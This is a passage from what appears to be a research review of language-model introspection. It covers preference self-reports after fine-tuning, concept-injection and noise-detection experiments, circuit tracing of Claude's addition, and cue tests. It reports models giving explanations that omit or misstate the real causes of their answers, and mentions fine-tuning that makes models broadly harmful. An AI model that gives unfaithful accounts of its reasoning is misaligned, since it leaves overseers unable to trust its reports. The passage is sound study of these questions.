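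A one-word answer about risk is weak evidence, because a guess between "risk" and "safety" is right half the time. A correct answer may also have a simpler cause than introspection. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the risk task had roughly the effect of adding one fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, to the activations. For a model trained to play safe, the words most closely associated with this vector included "cautious", "lowering" and "clarinet". A constant push towards caution would make the model choose safe options and also favour the word "cautious" when asked for an adjective. Lindsey takes the success of steering vectors on this task as a sign that such reports rely partly on an introspective mechanism. The simpler explanation seems just as likely until someone asks the same model to describe a stranger, because if it calls the stranger cautious too, its answer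 about itself is little evidence of introspection.

Reports about conditional behaviour have been harder to reproduce. Wang and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger. The trained model did this almost perfectly on new examples, but it did worse than the original model on questions about whether it had such a trigger.

A model's self-description can also change to match a second round of training. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models on data known to make them broadly harmful, then on data known to reverse the effect. The models rated themselves significantly more harmful after the first round than before it or after the second.

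In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) found that training a model to avoid certain ingredients did not make it better at reporting that it avoided them. Agarwal trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without five common ingredients, including garlic and butter. One version learned by imitating recipes with the ingredients replaced, and another received a reward for leaving them out. When asked what they would cook with, both versions left out all five for about 90% of dishes, compared with 4% before training. Agarwal then asked them to list ingredients that a traditional chef would use and they would avoid. The imitation-trained version named an average of 0.16 of the five and the rewarded version 0.07, compared with 0.48 for the untrained model.

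That question is a flawed test of self-knowledge because, to report that it avoids garlic, the model has to write "garlic", which the training discouraged. Both versions also mentioned the five ingredients less often when describing what a professional chef would use, with the share of dishes for which they named at least one falling from 93% to 36% and 14%. The training may therefore have suppressed the words without removing the model's information about its own habits. A tester can avoid this problem by choosing a preference that the model can report without producing anything it has learned to avoid.

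### Random weights for a hundred characters

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for numbers instead of one-word descriptions. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos. The options in each case differed on five attributes, which for condos included floor area and ceiling height. They gave each attribute a random weight from −100 to 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

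The team fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each character. They then had the models make 50 new choices for each character and estimated the weights behind those choices. In separate conversations, they showed the models two options and asked how heavily they were weighting each attribute, telling them not to reveal the choice.

The design blocks several ways in which a model could give the right numbers without having learned anything about how it now chooses:

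| How the model might get the numbers right | What prevents it |
|---|---|
| It guesses what most people want | The weights are random |
| It repeats a description it has read | The weights never appear in the training text |
| It looks back at its own choices and works out the weights | Each choice and each report has its own conversation |
| It reports older preferences that survived the fine-tuning | The team also asks the original models and compares their answers |

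The last control matters because fine-tuning is imperfect. The weights behind the models' new choices correlated with the random targets at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so some of the old common-sense preferences may have remained. If so, a model could have scored above zero by guessing.

The reported weights correlated with the weights behind the choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models' reports correlated with those weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so guessing explains very little of the result. A correlation of 0.54 is still modest, since it means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights.

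The same paper shows why random weights are necessary. For 100 characters not used in the fine-tuning, the models chose according to whatever preferences they already assumed those characters had. Their reports about these characters correlated with their choices at 0.46 and 0.40, nearly as high as for the characters used in the fine-tuning. But common sense might have produced both the choices and the reports, so these correlations are weak evidence of self-knowledge.

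Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call this the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind. They also point out that an outsider can estimate the weights from enough of the model's choices, as Plunkett and colleagues did. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model has information an outside observer could not get.

### Three sets of weights

Atkinson and colleagues used the same design and made its comparisons explicit. For each character they compare three lists of five weights, or vectors:

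- The **target** vector contains the random weights that determined the choices in the training examples.
- The **behavioural** vector contains the weights that best predict the trained model's own choices. A logistic regression finds them from the differences between the two options in each pair and the probability that the model gives to each option.
- The **reported** vector is the average of the weights the model states over 24 requests.

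Decision performance is the correlation between target and behavioural vectors, and faithfulness is the correlation between behavioural and reported vectors. Here is an invented example, for a character who buys bicycles:

| Attribute | Target | Behavioural | First report | Later report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gears | 100 | 100 | 40 | 80 |
| Price | 40 | 20 | −80 | 20 |
| Luggage capacity | −20 | 0 | 60 | 20 |
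| Age | −40 | −60 | −40 | −60 |
| Length of warranty | −80 | −60 | 20 | −60 |

To generate the training choices, a program rescales each attribute to a 0–1 scale, multiplies it by its target weight and adds the results. A bicycle with the most gears, the longest warranty and the lowest value on everything else scores 100 − 80 = 20. One with the highest price and the lowest value on everything else scores 40, so the character buys that one.

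Each column of weights adds up to zero, so the correlation between the two columns is the sum of their row-by-row products divided by the square root of (sum of squares of the first column × sum of squares of the second).

- **Decision performance:** the products add up to 10,000 + 800 + 0 + 2,400 + 4,800 = 18,000. The sums of squares are 20,000 and 17,600, so the correlation is 18,000 / 18,762 = 0.96.
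- **Faithfulness of the first report:** the products add up to 4,000 − 1,600 + 0 + 2,400 − 1,200 = 3,600. The sums of squares are 17,600 and 13,600, so the correlation is 3,600 / 15,471 = 0.23.
- **Faithfulness of the later report:** the products add up to 8,000 + 400 + 0 + 3,600 + 3,600 = 15,600. The sums of squares are 17,600 and 14,400, so the correlation is 15,600 / 15,920 = 0.98.

The model chooses almost exactly as trained, but its first report is close to what anyone might say about bicycles, that more gears and luggage space are good and a high price is bad. Its second report describes its choices better, though the choices themselves have not changed.

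Faithfulness uses the behavioural vector because the model may not have learned the target exactly. The target gives luggage capacity a weight of −20, but luggage capacity doesn't affect the model's choices, so a report of zero would be correct.

A report can have a high correlation and still be misleading, because correlation ignores the scale of the numbers and any constant added to them. Halving every number in the later report and adding 30 gives 70, 40, 40, 0 and 0. The faithfulness is still 0.98, but the report now indicates indifference to age and warranty, although the model prefers newer bicycles with shorter warranties. A tester who needs to know the direction of a model's preferences should also compare the signs of the numbers.

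### Choices come first and accurate reports later

Atkinson and colleagues trained adapters for Qwen3, Alibaba's family of downloadable language models, on the choices of 100 characters. The training never included self-reports. In their main run, which used the 32-billion-parameter model, decision performance was 0.82 at checkpoint 1000, but faithfulness was about 0.25. By checkpoint 3000, decision performance had risen to 0.92 and faithfulness to 0.83. Someone who stopped at checkpoint 1000 because the choices looked good would have had a model that described those choices very poorly.

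Faithfulness also varied with model size. In a comparison of five Qwen3 models, all reached a decision performance of about 0.9. Before training, every model except the smallest had been more faithful than chance, presumably because common sense shaped both its choices and its reports. The new random preferences broke that link, and only the largest model began to recover its earlier faithfulness. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended with negative faithfulness, meaning their reports tended to run opposite to their choices. Atkinson and colleagues have no firm explanation for this.

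They do have evidence that where a preference is stored affects how faithfully a model reports it. When they removed the adapter layer by layer, they found that the preferences in the later checkpoint were five or six layers nearer the input than those in the earlier one. They suspected that the parts of the network that put information into words can use only preferences stored early enough. To test this, they retrained the 40-layer, 14-billion-parameter model, changing only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers. Its reports became much more faithful than when all layers were trained. Training only later layers gave faithfulness around zero or negative, so the improvement did not come simply from training fewer weights. Why longer training moves the preferences towards the input remains unexplained.

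The delay may depend on how the tester asks, since all these figures come from models that answered immediately. In a single run where the 32-billion-parameter model wrote out its reasoning first, faithfulness stayed comparatively high throughout training, without the early collapse. Perhaps the early checkpoint had usable information that it did not use when answering immediately. But written reasoning weakens one of the controls, because a model could make a few trial choices in its notes and infer its weights from those.

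The delay also didn't appear in Google's Gemma 4. Of 15 training runs with different model sizes and settings, only some with the 31-billion-parameter model produced both good choices and faithful reports. In those runs, choices and reports improved together. In the other runs with good choices, faithfulness stayed at 0.3 or below. So a tester can't assume that longer training will eventually make a model's reports accurate.

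### Whether choosing and reporting use the same weights

A faithful report could still be ungrounded. Atkinson and colleagues tested for grounding by checking whether the same parts of an adapter produce both the choices and the reports.

The team took 32 new characters and trained two small adapters for each, one on top of checkpoint 1000 and one on top of checkpoint 3000. Both versions of the model chose well, but only the one built on checkpoint 3000 reported faithfully. The team then estimated how much each part of the adapter contributed to the model's choices and, separately, to its reports. Attribution similarity is the cosine similarity of these two sets of contributions. It is 1 if the parts matter in the same proportions for both tasks and 0 if the two sets are unrelated.

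The faithful models averaged 0.34 and the unfaithful ones 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.16 to 0.36. In a further test, the team switched on only the parts of the adapter that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. Faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than unfaithful ones to recover the same share.

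This is good evidence that the two groups work differently, but weaker evidence that shared weights make a report faithful. Every faithful model used one checkpoint and every unfaithful model used the other, so any other difference between the checkpoints would also appear in all 32 pairs. A comparison within checkpoint 1000 avoids this problem. Across its 100 characters, attribution similarity rose with faithfulness, but the correlation was only 0.20 (interval 0.01 to 0.38).

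The two groups' scores also overlap, so the method can't yet be used to judge an individual model. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a faithful model with a low score might be a correct confabulator, meaning its report is accurate but comes from a separate source.

### Looking up a preference or monitoring a decision

Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test whether their models introspect. Training on the choices may also have taught the models a matching description. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, describe the general problem that an intervention can change both a state and the report about it without the report depending on the state. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, measured such a bypass in models trained to report their own activations.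 These models did well on ordinary text but often failed when the team overwrote the activation.

Language models can also describe rules that have nothing to do with themselves. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on the inputs and outputs of a function, such as 3*x* + 2, under a meaningless code name. The model could then identify the function, but this is not introspection. The preference experiments may rely on the same ability. Their training examples asked the model to imagine being Macbeth, so it may have learned a fact about Macbeth's taste in condos and repeated it when asked.

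A report that retrieves a stored preference can still be grounded. If the model stores Macbeth's weights once and uses them both to choose and to report, an engineer who altered them would change both the choices and the report. If fine-tuning has stored the weights twice, the engineer could change the choices without changing the report. The overlap that Atkinson and colleagues found suggests that faithful models rely at least partly on a single store.

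Neither arrangement requires the model to monitor a decision as it happens, and this design cannot show whether it does. Macbeth's preference weights are the same in every choice, so a model that looked them up would give the same report as one that observed them affecting its decision. An experimenter can tell these apart only by changing something during a single run and checking whether the report changes to match.

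The difference matters most in unfamiliar situations. Morris and Plunkett argue that stored self-knowledge may fail there, because training cannot supply a correct description for every context. If a model starts to choose differently when a prompt mentions a deadline, a report based on stored self-knowledge will still describe the old choices.

The preferences in these experiments are also unusually easy to state. Each attribute has one fixed weight, whatever the values of the others. A real tenant might care about a lift only if the flat is above the second floor, or refuse any flat over a certain rent, and five fixed weights can't express either preference. Atkinson and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to more complex reports.

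## Altering a computation and asking the model what changed

An experimenter can test whether a model can report its current internal state, and not just a stored preference, by changing its activations while it runs and asking whether it detected anything. The prompt is the same with and without the change, so the model can't infer the answer from the text. The experimenter knows whether a change was made and can check the model's answer against that.

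### Concept injection

The best-known version of this test is concept injection, which Lindsey tried on Anthropic's Claude models. It works as follows:

1. The experimenter types "Tell me about dust" and records the activations at one layer just before the model replies.
2. The experimenter does the same for many other words and subtracts their average. The remaining numbers, called the concept vector, roughly represent dust as opposed to other topics.
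3. In a new conversation, the prompt explains that researchers can inject thoughts into the model's activations and do so on some trials. It then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
4. The experimenter multiplies the concept vector by a chosen strength and adds it to the activations at the same layer, from just before the question to the end of the answer.
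5. On sham trials, the model gets the same prompt and the experimenter adds nothing.

A second language model grades the answers. An answer succeeds if it is coherent, claims to detect a thought, names the right concept, and makes the claim before mentioning the concept. These rules follow from Lindsey's four conditions for introspection. Naming the concept tests accuracy, the comparison with sham trials tests grounding, and requiring the claim to come first ensures that the model did not infer the injection from its own text. The yes-or-no question gives indirect evidence for the last condition, internal registration, because an injected vector can directly make a model say "dust", but answering that it detects a thought takes a further step.

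Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best strength and layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. None of the commercially released Claude models claimed to detect a thought in 100 sham trials. At low strengths, Opus 4.1 typically denied noticing anything, though in one denial, with the vector for "ocean", it added that the ocean remained calm. When the strength was too high, it lost track of the question. With the vector for "dust", for example, it described a speck of dust.

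Lindsey also ran a test that never mentions injection. The experimenter puts a random word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and then asks whether the model meant to say it. Opus 4.1 normally calls the word an accident. If the experimenter injects the vector for "bread" before the word appears, the model more often claims the word as its own and may invent a reason, much as people did in the choice-blindness studies. Injecting the vector only after the word appears does not have this effect. The model's answer therefore depends partly on its earlier activations, not just on how well the word fits the text.

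### Hits, false alarms and d′

A count of correct detections means little without a count of false alarms. The hit rate, H, is the share of altered trials on which the model reports a change, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sham trials on which it does. Psychologists combine them in a measure called d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.05) is −1.64. A d′ of zero means the model's answers do not distinguish altered trials from sham trials.

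If a model answers yes on all of 100 altered trials and all of 100 sham trials, its hit and false-alarm rates are both 100%. Because z(1) is infinite, testers usually subtract half a trial from each count of yes answers, which makes both rates 99.5%. Then d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = 2.58 − 2.58 = 0, although the model reported every alteration. A model with 30% hits and 5% false alarms has d′ = −0.52 − (−1.64) = 1.12.

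If the model only answers yes or no, its AUROC is 0.5 + (H − F)/2.

| Model's answers | Hits | False alarms | d′ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Often yes | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | 0.6 |
| Seldom yes | 30% | 5% | 1.12 | 0.625 |
| Always right, 100 trials of each kind | 100% | 0% | 5.15 | 1 |

The model that often says yes catches far more alterations than the one that seldom does, but its answers are less informative.

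Lindsey's 20% counts only trials in which the model both detected the change and named the concept, so the hit rate for detection alone is at least 20%. If we use 20% and count zero false alarms in 100 sham trials as half of one, d′ is about 1.7. If the true false-alarm rate were 3%, which 100 trials without a false alarm can only just rule out, d′ would be about 1.0. When false alarms are rare, a tester needs many sham trials to estimate d′ precisely.

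### Controls beyond sham trials

Sham trials expose a model that says yes to everything. Other false positives need other controls:

| What the model may really be doing | Control that exposes it |
|---|---|
| Saying yes because the injection pushes every answer towards yes | The same injection during unrelated questions whose answer is no |
| Reacting to damage of any kind | A random disturbance that does equal damage |
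| Reading its own odd output | A separate reader who sees only the output |
| Reacting to anything unusual, including the prompt | A prompt that makes the model's state unusual without an injection |

Lindsey ran the control with unrelated questions on Opus 4.1 and found no increase in yes answers. Other models may show an increase. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Ely Hahami and colleagues, which found that asking a model whether something changed partly measures a general shift towards answering yes.

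Lindsey also injected random vectors. Opus 4.1 detected none of them until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength in the main experiment, and at that length it detected only 9 in 100. But vectors of equal length may not affect the model equally. Ferrara (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* that a random direction mostly misses the directions the network uses. Ferrara therefore adjusts the random vector until it changes the model's next-word probabilities as much as the real alteration does, but achieved a close match in only one of eight models.

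An output reader is needed when the altered model has already written something, and it can be an unaltered copy of the same model. Ferrara planned to use a copy, a stronger model and a trained classifier, and to take the best of their three scores as the one to beat, but the main experiments used only the copy. Using only the copy doesn't matter for a negative result, but a positive result would need the stronger readers too.

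Singh and colleagues added the last control because, when every trial is either normal or injected, "someone altered my activations" and "something is odd here" are true on exactly the same trials. On the added trials, they leave the activations unaltered but use "gaslight" prompts, which tell the model that it is obsessed with some concept and relates everything to it.

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and a fair number of hits, but they also frequently classed gaslight trials as injections. This is weak evidence by itself, because the only other answer available was that nothing had happened. When the team added a third option, that the prompt had manipulated the model, Llama performed near chance and favoured the answer "injection", while Qwen favoured "nothing". Gemma 3 27B also did fairly well with two options and failed with three.

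The models' reports evidently do not track injections specifically, but it is less clear that this counts against introspection. A person may notice a strange mood without knowing whether a drug or a conversation caused it, and Singh and colleagues themselves accept that a system could monitor its states without knowing where they came from.

### A large negative result

Ferrara tested eight downloadable models with 0.5 billion to 15 billion weights. Each test used an item from an ordinary benchmark. Ferrara altered one part of the model's computation and asked the model whether anything had changed. The alterations set activations to zero, rescaled them, added noise to them or replaced them, whereas Lindsey's added a known concept.

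No model's answers distinguished altered trials from sham trials. The most precise estimate comes from 11,216 pairs of trials on two models, which gave a d′ of 0.004 and an AUROC of about 0.5007. With so many trials, even a uselessly small difference can be statistically significant, so Ferrara used an equivalence test to limit how large the true effect could be. It put the advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points of AUROC. That bound depends on how the scorer treats unreadable answers. Counting them as "no" instead of dropping the pair moves d′ to −0.12, and Ferrara draws no conclusion from whether d′ is positive or negative.

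Models can get the same score with different answering habits. In the test of all eight models, Qwen2.5 7B answered no on every readable altered or sham trial, while Mistral 7B answered yes on 95% of altered trials and 90% of sham trials.

Ferrara ran two checks to show that the test could have found an effect. In the first, a probe on the activations distinguished altered from unaltered runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral, where chance was 50%. Probes at deeper layers made no errors on 48 held-out cases. In the second, Ferrara fine-tuned a copy of Qwen to report one kind of alteration. The tuned copy detected all 100 new alterations and raised no false alarms in 100 sham trials, an AUROC of about 1.0. Ferrara concludes that the information is present in the model but does not show up in what the model says.

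The probe result seems to be limited evidence. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), Rubin, Timmel and colleagues disturbed one of nine sentences inside networks with random, untrained weights. A probe reading a later word picked out the disturbed sentence 31.5% of the time, compared with 11.5% without a disturbance. A disturbance can therefore easily leave a trace that a probe can read, and finding one doesn't show that a model was close to reporting the disturbance.

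In Qwen, the alteration affected the model's confidence but not its yes-or-no answer. The model always answered "no", with an average confidence of 0.62 on altered trials and 0.86 on sham trials. Confidence alone separated the two kinds of trial with an AUROC of 0.647. A tester who recorded only the answers would have missed this. But an alteration might lower a model's confidence in its answer to any question, so the control with unrelated questions is needed here too.

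Ferrara's random disturbances also complicate the conclusion that the models detect no changes. GLM-4 9B reported a change on 38% of trials with a random disturbance, 7% of trials with the intended alteration, and 5% of sham trials. With the random disturbance as the signal, d′ is about 1.4. Ferrara interprets such figures as a reaction to disturbance in general and warns that these rates, unlike the main results, do not come from matched pairs. That caution is fair, but the model's reports were still sensitive to some changes in its computation.

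### Models that notice noise, or locate an injection

In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can detect random disturbances. Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero, and Gaussian noise adds random numbers drawn from a bell curve. The team showed models a sentence and asked whether anyone had applied such a disturbance. When there was no disturbance, no model answered yes more than 12.6% of the time. At the strongest settings, most models answered yes at least 66% of the time for dropout and 95.9% for noise. Even combining these minimum hit rates with the highest false-alarm rate gives a d′ of about 1.6 for dropout and 2.9 for noise. Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B did less well.

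In most of the models, yes answers rose smoothly with the strength of the disturbance. This could mean that the models detected the disturbance, but the same rise would occur if the disturbance made them more likely to answer yes to any question, so these rates alone can't show what the models detect.

Asking where the change happened avoids that problem. Zou and colleagues gave models a prompt with ten labelled words and injected a concept vector at one of them or at none. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". The team scored only the first piece of text the model produced, so the model had no earlier output of its own to read. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

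| Model | Right position after an injection | "None" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Random vectors of the same length left accuracy below chance, so the size of the change doesn't explain the result. The meaning of the words doesn't explain it either, because models seldom picked the concept word's position when the team wrote the word into the prompt and injected nothing. The figures somewhat overstate the models' accuracy because the team kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in a preliminary round, though it used different concepts and words for selecting components and for the final test.

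### Noticing that something changed without knowing what

In Lindsey's test, a model has to notice the injection and name the injected concept, which may be separate abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models detect that something unusual has happened without reliably identifying it, and that they name the right concept only because the injected vector makes them talk about it.

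As evidence, they report that models' guesses about the injected concept were unrelated to it in meaning, whereas we might expect a model with partial access to "ocean" to guess "river". Priming helped models identify the concept far more than it helped them detect the injection. Models also identified the concept correctly far less often when the injection stopped before they responded. Lindsey's results with random vectors are consistent with this, since the words Opus 4.1 claimed to notice ("mirror", "Pennsylvania") followed no pattern.

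Lederman and Mahowald compare their account with Nisbett and Wilson's. In their account, the model detects an anomaly, then confabulates the anomaly's content. If so, a model's "yes" is better evidence than its description of the anomaly.

A different experiment suggests that models can report some information about the content of an injection. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept during the first turn of a conversation and stopped the injection before asking about it, so it could affect the model's answer only through what the model had stored from the earlier text. The model had to identify the concept by its number in a freshly shuffled list, so a greater tendency to say "ocean" would not have produced the right number. Its answers still carried information about which concept had been injected. Concept vectors shifted the models' reports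 by 21.1 percentage points on average, compared with 0.24 for noise of the same size.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim that identification is only a push towards certain words. But it doesn't show that the model identifies the concept by monitoring itself. The team says that an anomaly signal and a concept that persists in the stored activations could together produce both results.

### How a disturbance becomes a report

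Researchers have begun to trace the components involved. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a two-stage chain. By default, "gate" features make the model deny detecting anything. Earlier "evidence carrier" features respond to the injection and suppress the gates, which lets the model say yes. The study found these features with a transcoder, a separately trained approximation of parts of the network. Zou and colleagues point out that such an approximation may not match the network's own computation.

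They looked instead at attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to the word being processed. In each model they found 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers, about 3–4% of all heads, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer. They tested the two groups by swapping recorded outputs between runs:

- Putting the gate heads' outputs from an injected run into a normal run made the model report a position more often. The reverse swap made it answer "none" more often, even when the router heads kept their outputs from an injected run.
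- The team then took the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one word and the router heads' outputs from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' word on 38–40% of trials and the gate heads' word on 3–5%.

The gate heads therefore mainly affect whether the model reports a change, and the router heads affect which position it gives. This may also explain why a model can deny an injection that is visibly shaping its answer, as Opus 4.1 did with the ocean, though Zou and colleagues did not study Claude.

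Models locate some concepts more accurately than others. For the well-located concepts, the largest injected change that reached the gate heads was only 8–22% bigger, but the heads responded to it 20–80% more strongly because it lay closer to the direction they read. Whether a model reports a change seems to depend less on the size of the change than on how closely it matches what these few heads respond to.

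### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What the experimenters changed | What the model had to answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Added a concept, at the best layer and strength | Whether there was a thought, and which | About 20% right, no false alarms in 100 |
| Fornasiere and colleagues | Added dropout or noise, at many strengths | Whether there was a disturbance | Most models good at high strength |
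| Ferrara | Removed, rescaled or replaced activations, mainly at layer 16 | Whether anything had changed | No better than guessing |
| Zou and colleagues | Added a concept, at the best layer and strength | Which of ten words, or none | 44–66% right |
| Rubin and colleagues | Added a concept or a random vector | Which of nine sentences | 38% or 90% right, depending on layer |

Several of the positive studies searched for the layer and strength at which models did best, whereas Ferrara's main experiment used one layer in all eight models and, for most of them, one strength. The layer alone can greatly affect the result. When Rubin and colleagues injected vectors of the same relative strength into OLMo 3, a 32-billion-weight model, it found the right sentence 89.6% of the time for injections at layer 0 and 37.7% at layer 6. But Ferrara also tried six layers in three of the models and still found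 nothing, so the choice of layer cannot fully explain why the studies disagree.

The kind of alteration may matter more. Zeroing an activation removes information, while concept injection adds a strong signal that does not belong in the context. If gate heads respond to particular directions, removing information may give them little to respond to. The obvious test would be to apply both kinds of alteration to the same models and ask the same question, but nobody in these studies did this.

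Wording also has large effects. In Zou's task, Llama found the right position 71.6% of the time when the labels were digits in order, but 27.2% when they were number words in random order. With shuffled digits, it answered "none" on only 13.3% of the trials without an injection, a false-alarm rate of 87%. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, injection raised its yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested any awareness of the concept.

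Models also differ in how readily they answer such questions. Lindsey found that some older Claude models did better in versions trained not to refuse requests, although other such versions raised many false alarms. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* likewise finds that refusal and introspection work against each other in many current models. In Ferrara's study, Qwen always answered "no", possibly because of a habit of denial learned in training rather than a lack of information, and a fine-tuned copy did report accurately. Model size explains the differences less well, since Zou's models were as small as many of Ferrara's.

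A tester should report detection results with the model, alteration, layer, strength and question wording used, and should choose these settings on trials that don't count toward the final score. A failure at one setting is weak evidence that the model would fail at every setting.

### Is detecting an anomaly introspection?

Even if a model passed every control above, Singh and colleagues would not call this introspection in the strong sense. They require the report to come from a second-order representation, which represents another of the model's representations as having some property, such as having been manipulated. They contrast this with a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Such a rule could have an excellent d′ without monitoring anything in the sense they intend. To tell the two apart, researchers need experiments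 in which the two would produce different results and, ultimately, evidence about the network's internal organisation.

Functional accounts require less because they concern how information reaches the report. Zou and colleagues count detecting an anomaly as a form of introspective access if the report depends on the internal change, does not pass through the model's own text, and is more than a direct translation of the change into words. Ferrara's minimal definition requires one part of the computation to read or use the state of another, and a learned association is enough. Singh and colleagues object that a phrase like "introspective awareness" may lead readers to assume more than functional accounts require, though they do not accuse Lindsey of claiming more.

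Lindsey and Zou both found that random vectors are less noticeable to models than concept vectors of the same length. This counts against the simplest version of the rule, in which models respond only to the size of a change. A rule in which they respond to size along a few particular directions would fit the results much better, and the gate heads may implement little more than that.

An engineer who only wants a warning of tampering can ignore this dispute, because either kind of mechanism would do if it were reliable. The dispute matters to anyone who wants to trust the model's account of an ordinary decision, because a mechanism that responds only to anomalies would detect nothing when the model is working normally.

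## Comparing stated reasons with the real causes of an answer

When nobody has tampered with a model's activations, a tester can find out what caused an answer either by tracing the computation or by adding a cause to the question and measuring its effect.

### How a model added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got this, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

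The team traced the computation and found two parallel paths, neither of which carries a one. One path estimates the size of the sum, combining "near 36" with "near 60" to get "a sum near 92". The other finds only the last digit, combining "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" to get "ends in 5", as if looking them up in a memorised table. Together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training texts, but developed its method of adding because that method produced right answers. They traced both a bare sum and the conversation and found that the model used the same components in both, so the mismatch between its explanation and its method does not come from the phrasing of the question.

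Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, class this case as a "latent shortcut" and describe such explanations as lossy rather than false. That seems generous. The reply does leave out the estimate, and its first step resembles the last-digit path, but it also includes carrying the one, and nothing in the trace corresponds to that step. A better defence is that the question was ambiguous. Someone who saw the answer at a glance might also respond to "how did you get that?" by writing out the method they learned at school.

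### What tracing can and cannot show

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) traces computations in a replacement model, in which a transcoder replaces parts of the original network. The transcoder's units, called features, often respond to something a person can name, such as "ends in 9". For a given prompt, a program calculates how strongly each feature raises or lowers later features and discards the weak connections. Researchers then group the remaining features and name the groups, producing an attribution graph.

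The graph describes the replacement model, which matches the original imperfectly. It also takes the original's attention patterns as given, so it does not explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they published the successes. The lack of a carrying step in the graph is therefore weaker evidence than the presence of the two paths.

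To confirm what a graph shows, researchers change the features in the original model. The team did this for the "6 plus 9" feature in a text with no explicit arithmetic, a citation of volume 36 of a journal. The journal was founded in 1960, so the model could predict the publication year, 1995, by adding 36 to the year before, 1959. When the team replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998.

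Two findings from another model also support this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, without a replacement model, and found the same types of addition feature. Sutter, Yao and colleagues had already found that Llama 3.1 8B hardly relies on its apparent "carry" variable.

Naming the groups takes human judgement, and automating it is risky. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) had language models name the groups in graphs for about 200 addition problems. Most of the names identified digits and plus signs, and almost none described a step of arithmetic. The names still scored well on the standard measures of label quality, so a tester who trusted those scores would have missed both paths.

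### The cue test

A cue test needs no access to the network's internals, because the tester supplies the cause. The test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Miles Turpin and colleagues. In one version, which Barez and colleagues describe, Turpin's team rearranged the options in a prompt so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position on new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave detailed reasons that never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

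Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, used a more direct cue. The procedure was as follows:

1. Choose multiple-choice questions with one right option and at least two wrong ones. For each question, pick a wrong option, X.
2. Ask each question without a cue and record how often the model answers X.
3. Ask it again after adding the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)."
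4. Subtract the first rate from the second. The difference is the cue's effect on the answer.
5. Show the model the question with the cue and the answer X, ask why it chose X, and count the explanations that attribute the answer to the expert.

The table gives the results for 2,116 questions.

| Model | Rise in answers of X | Explanations that name the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% |
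| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3 8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 29.7 points | 1.8% or less |

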